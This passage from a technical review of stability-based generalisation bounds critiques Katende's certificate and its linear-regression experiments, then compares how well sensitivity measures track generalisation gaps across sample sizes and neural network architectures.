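Here $a_t$ limits how much a step can stretch the existing distance, and $b_t$ is the new difference the step adds. The final value, called a certificate, bounds the expected gap when it is computed for the worst neighbour. Katende also proves that some rules with zero training error and low excess risk cannot have a small certificate, and concludes that stability does not explain why they generalise. But these rules fit noisy labels, so their gap is at least as large as the noise, and their average replace-one sensitivity must be as large as the gap. The theorem therefore concerns rules with low excess risk and a large gap, and does not show that a rule can have high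 sensitivity and a small gap.

The experiments used linear regression with 256 examples and 512 features, averaged over five seeds, and compared each run with one neighbour, not the worst. Katende reports that the certificate predicts differences in generalisation, but the numbers give little support:

| Training | Certificate | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, step 0.05 | 0.0056 | 0.06044 | −0.0043 |
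| Gradient descent, step 0.4 | 0.0448 | 0.06045 | −0.0037 |
| Gradient descent, step 0.2 | 0.0224 | 0.06045 | −0.0041 |
| The same, shuffled labels | 0.0185 | 0.06045 | −0.0039 |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 0.00009 | 0.06044 | −0.004 |
| Adam | 28.3 | 0.2203 | 0.220 |

The certificate was eight times larger with the largest step than with the smallest, but the test error was almost the same. Stochastic gradient descent had a certificate 240 times smaller than gradient descent with step 0.2, but the same test error. Shuffling the labels made no difference either, which suggests that the models had learnt almost nothing from the true ones. Only Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes, fitted the training data perfectly. It had both a huge certificate and a large gap between training and test error, so the overall association between the two comes mainly from one untuned optimiser.

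### Predictions across sample sizes and architectures

Varying the sample size is the easiest test for a sensitivity measure to pass, because both the generalisation gap and most such measures shrink as data accumulate. The certified bounds of Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker fell as the number of two-dimensional training points grew, roughly as their theory predicts. A measure proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ would also pass. It would fail if the labels were coin flips and the rule memorised them, because the gap would then stay at 1/2 for any sample size.

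Comparing architectures on the same data removes this common trend. The table shows Yang and Chaudhari's results for gradient descent, measured in cross-entropy loss.

| Network | Task | Training examples | Estimated gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | digits, two classes | 50,000 | 0.052 | 0.045 |
| Fully connected | digits, ten classes | 1,100 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| LeNet-5 | digits, ten classes | 1,100 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
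| Fully connected | pictures, two classes | 2,000 | 0.597 | 0.580 |
| Wide residual network | pictures, two classes | 2,000 | 0.554 | 0.546 |
| Vision transformer | pictures, two classes | 2,000 | 0.529 | 0.546 |

On the ten-class digits, the estimates clearly separate the fully connected network from LeNet-5, which detects local patterns in a picture. On the two-class pictures, the measured gaps differ by at most 0.034, and the estimates have errors of up to half that size. The residual network and the transformer have the same measured gap but different estimates. All the estimates use the losses on omitted examples, so comparing them with the measured gap is close to comparing the gap with itself, even where the separation is clear.

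Feldman and Zhang compared four architectures on CIFAR-100 and found that they memorised largely the same pictures. The differences in their memorisation scores closely followed the differences in their test accuracy. This is also partly a result of how the score is defined, because the average score equals the gap between training and test accuracy, and the networks fit nearly all their training data.

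Worst-case measures do poorly in this comparison. The four networks in the random-label experiment have gaps between 0.14 and 0.49 on the true labels, but each has a uniform stability of about 0.9 or more, so their stabilities can hardly differ. Certified bounds loosen with each added layer because the intervals widen, so a deeper network can receive a worse bound even if its gap is no larger. Nickl and colleagues' estimate uses neither held-out data nor worst cases, but they tested it on one network at a time and left a comparison with other predictors of generalisation to future work.
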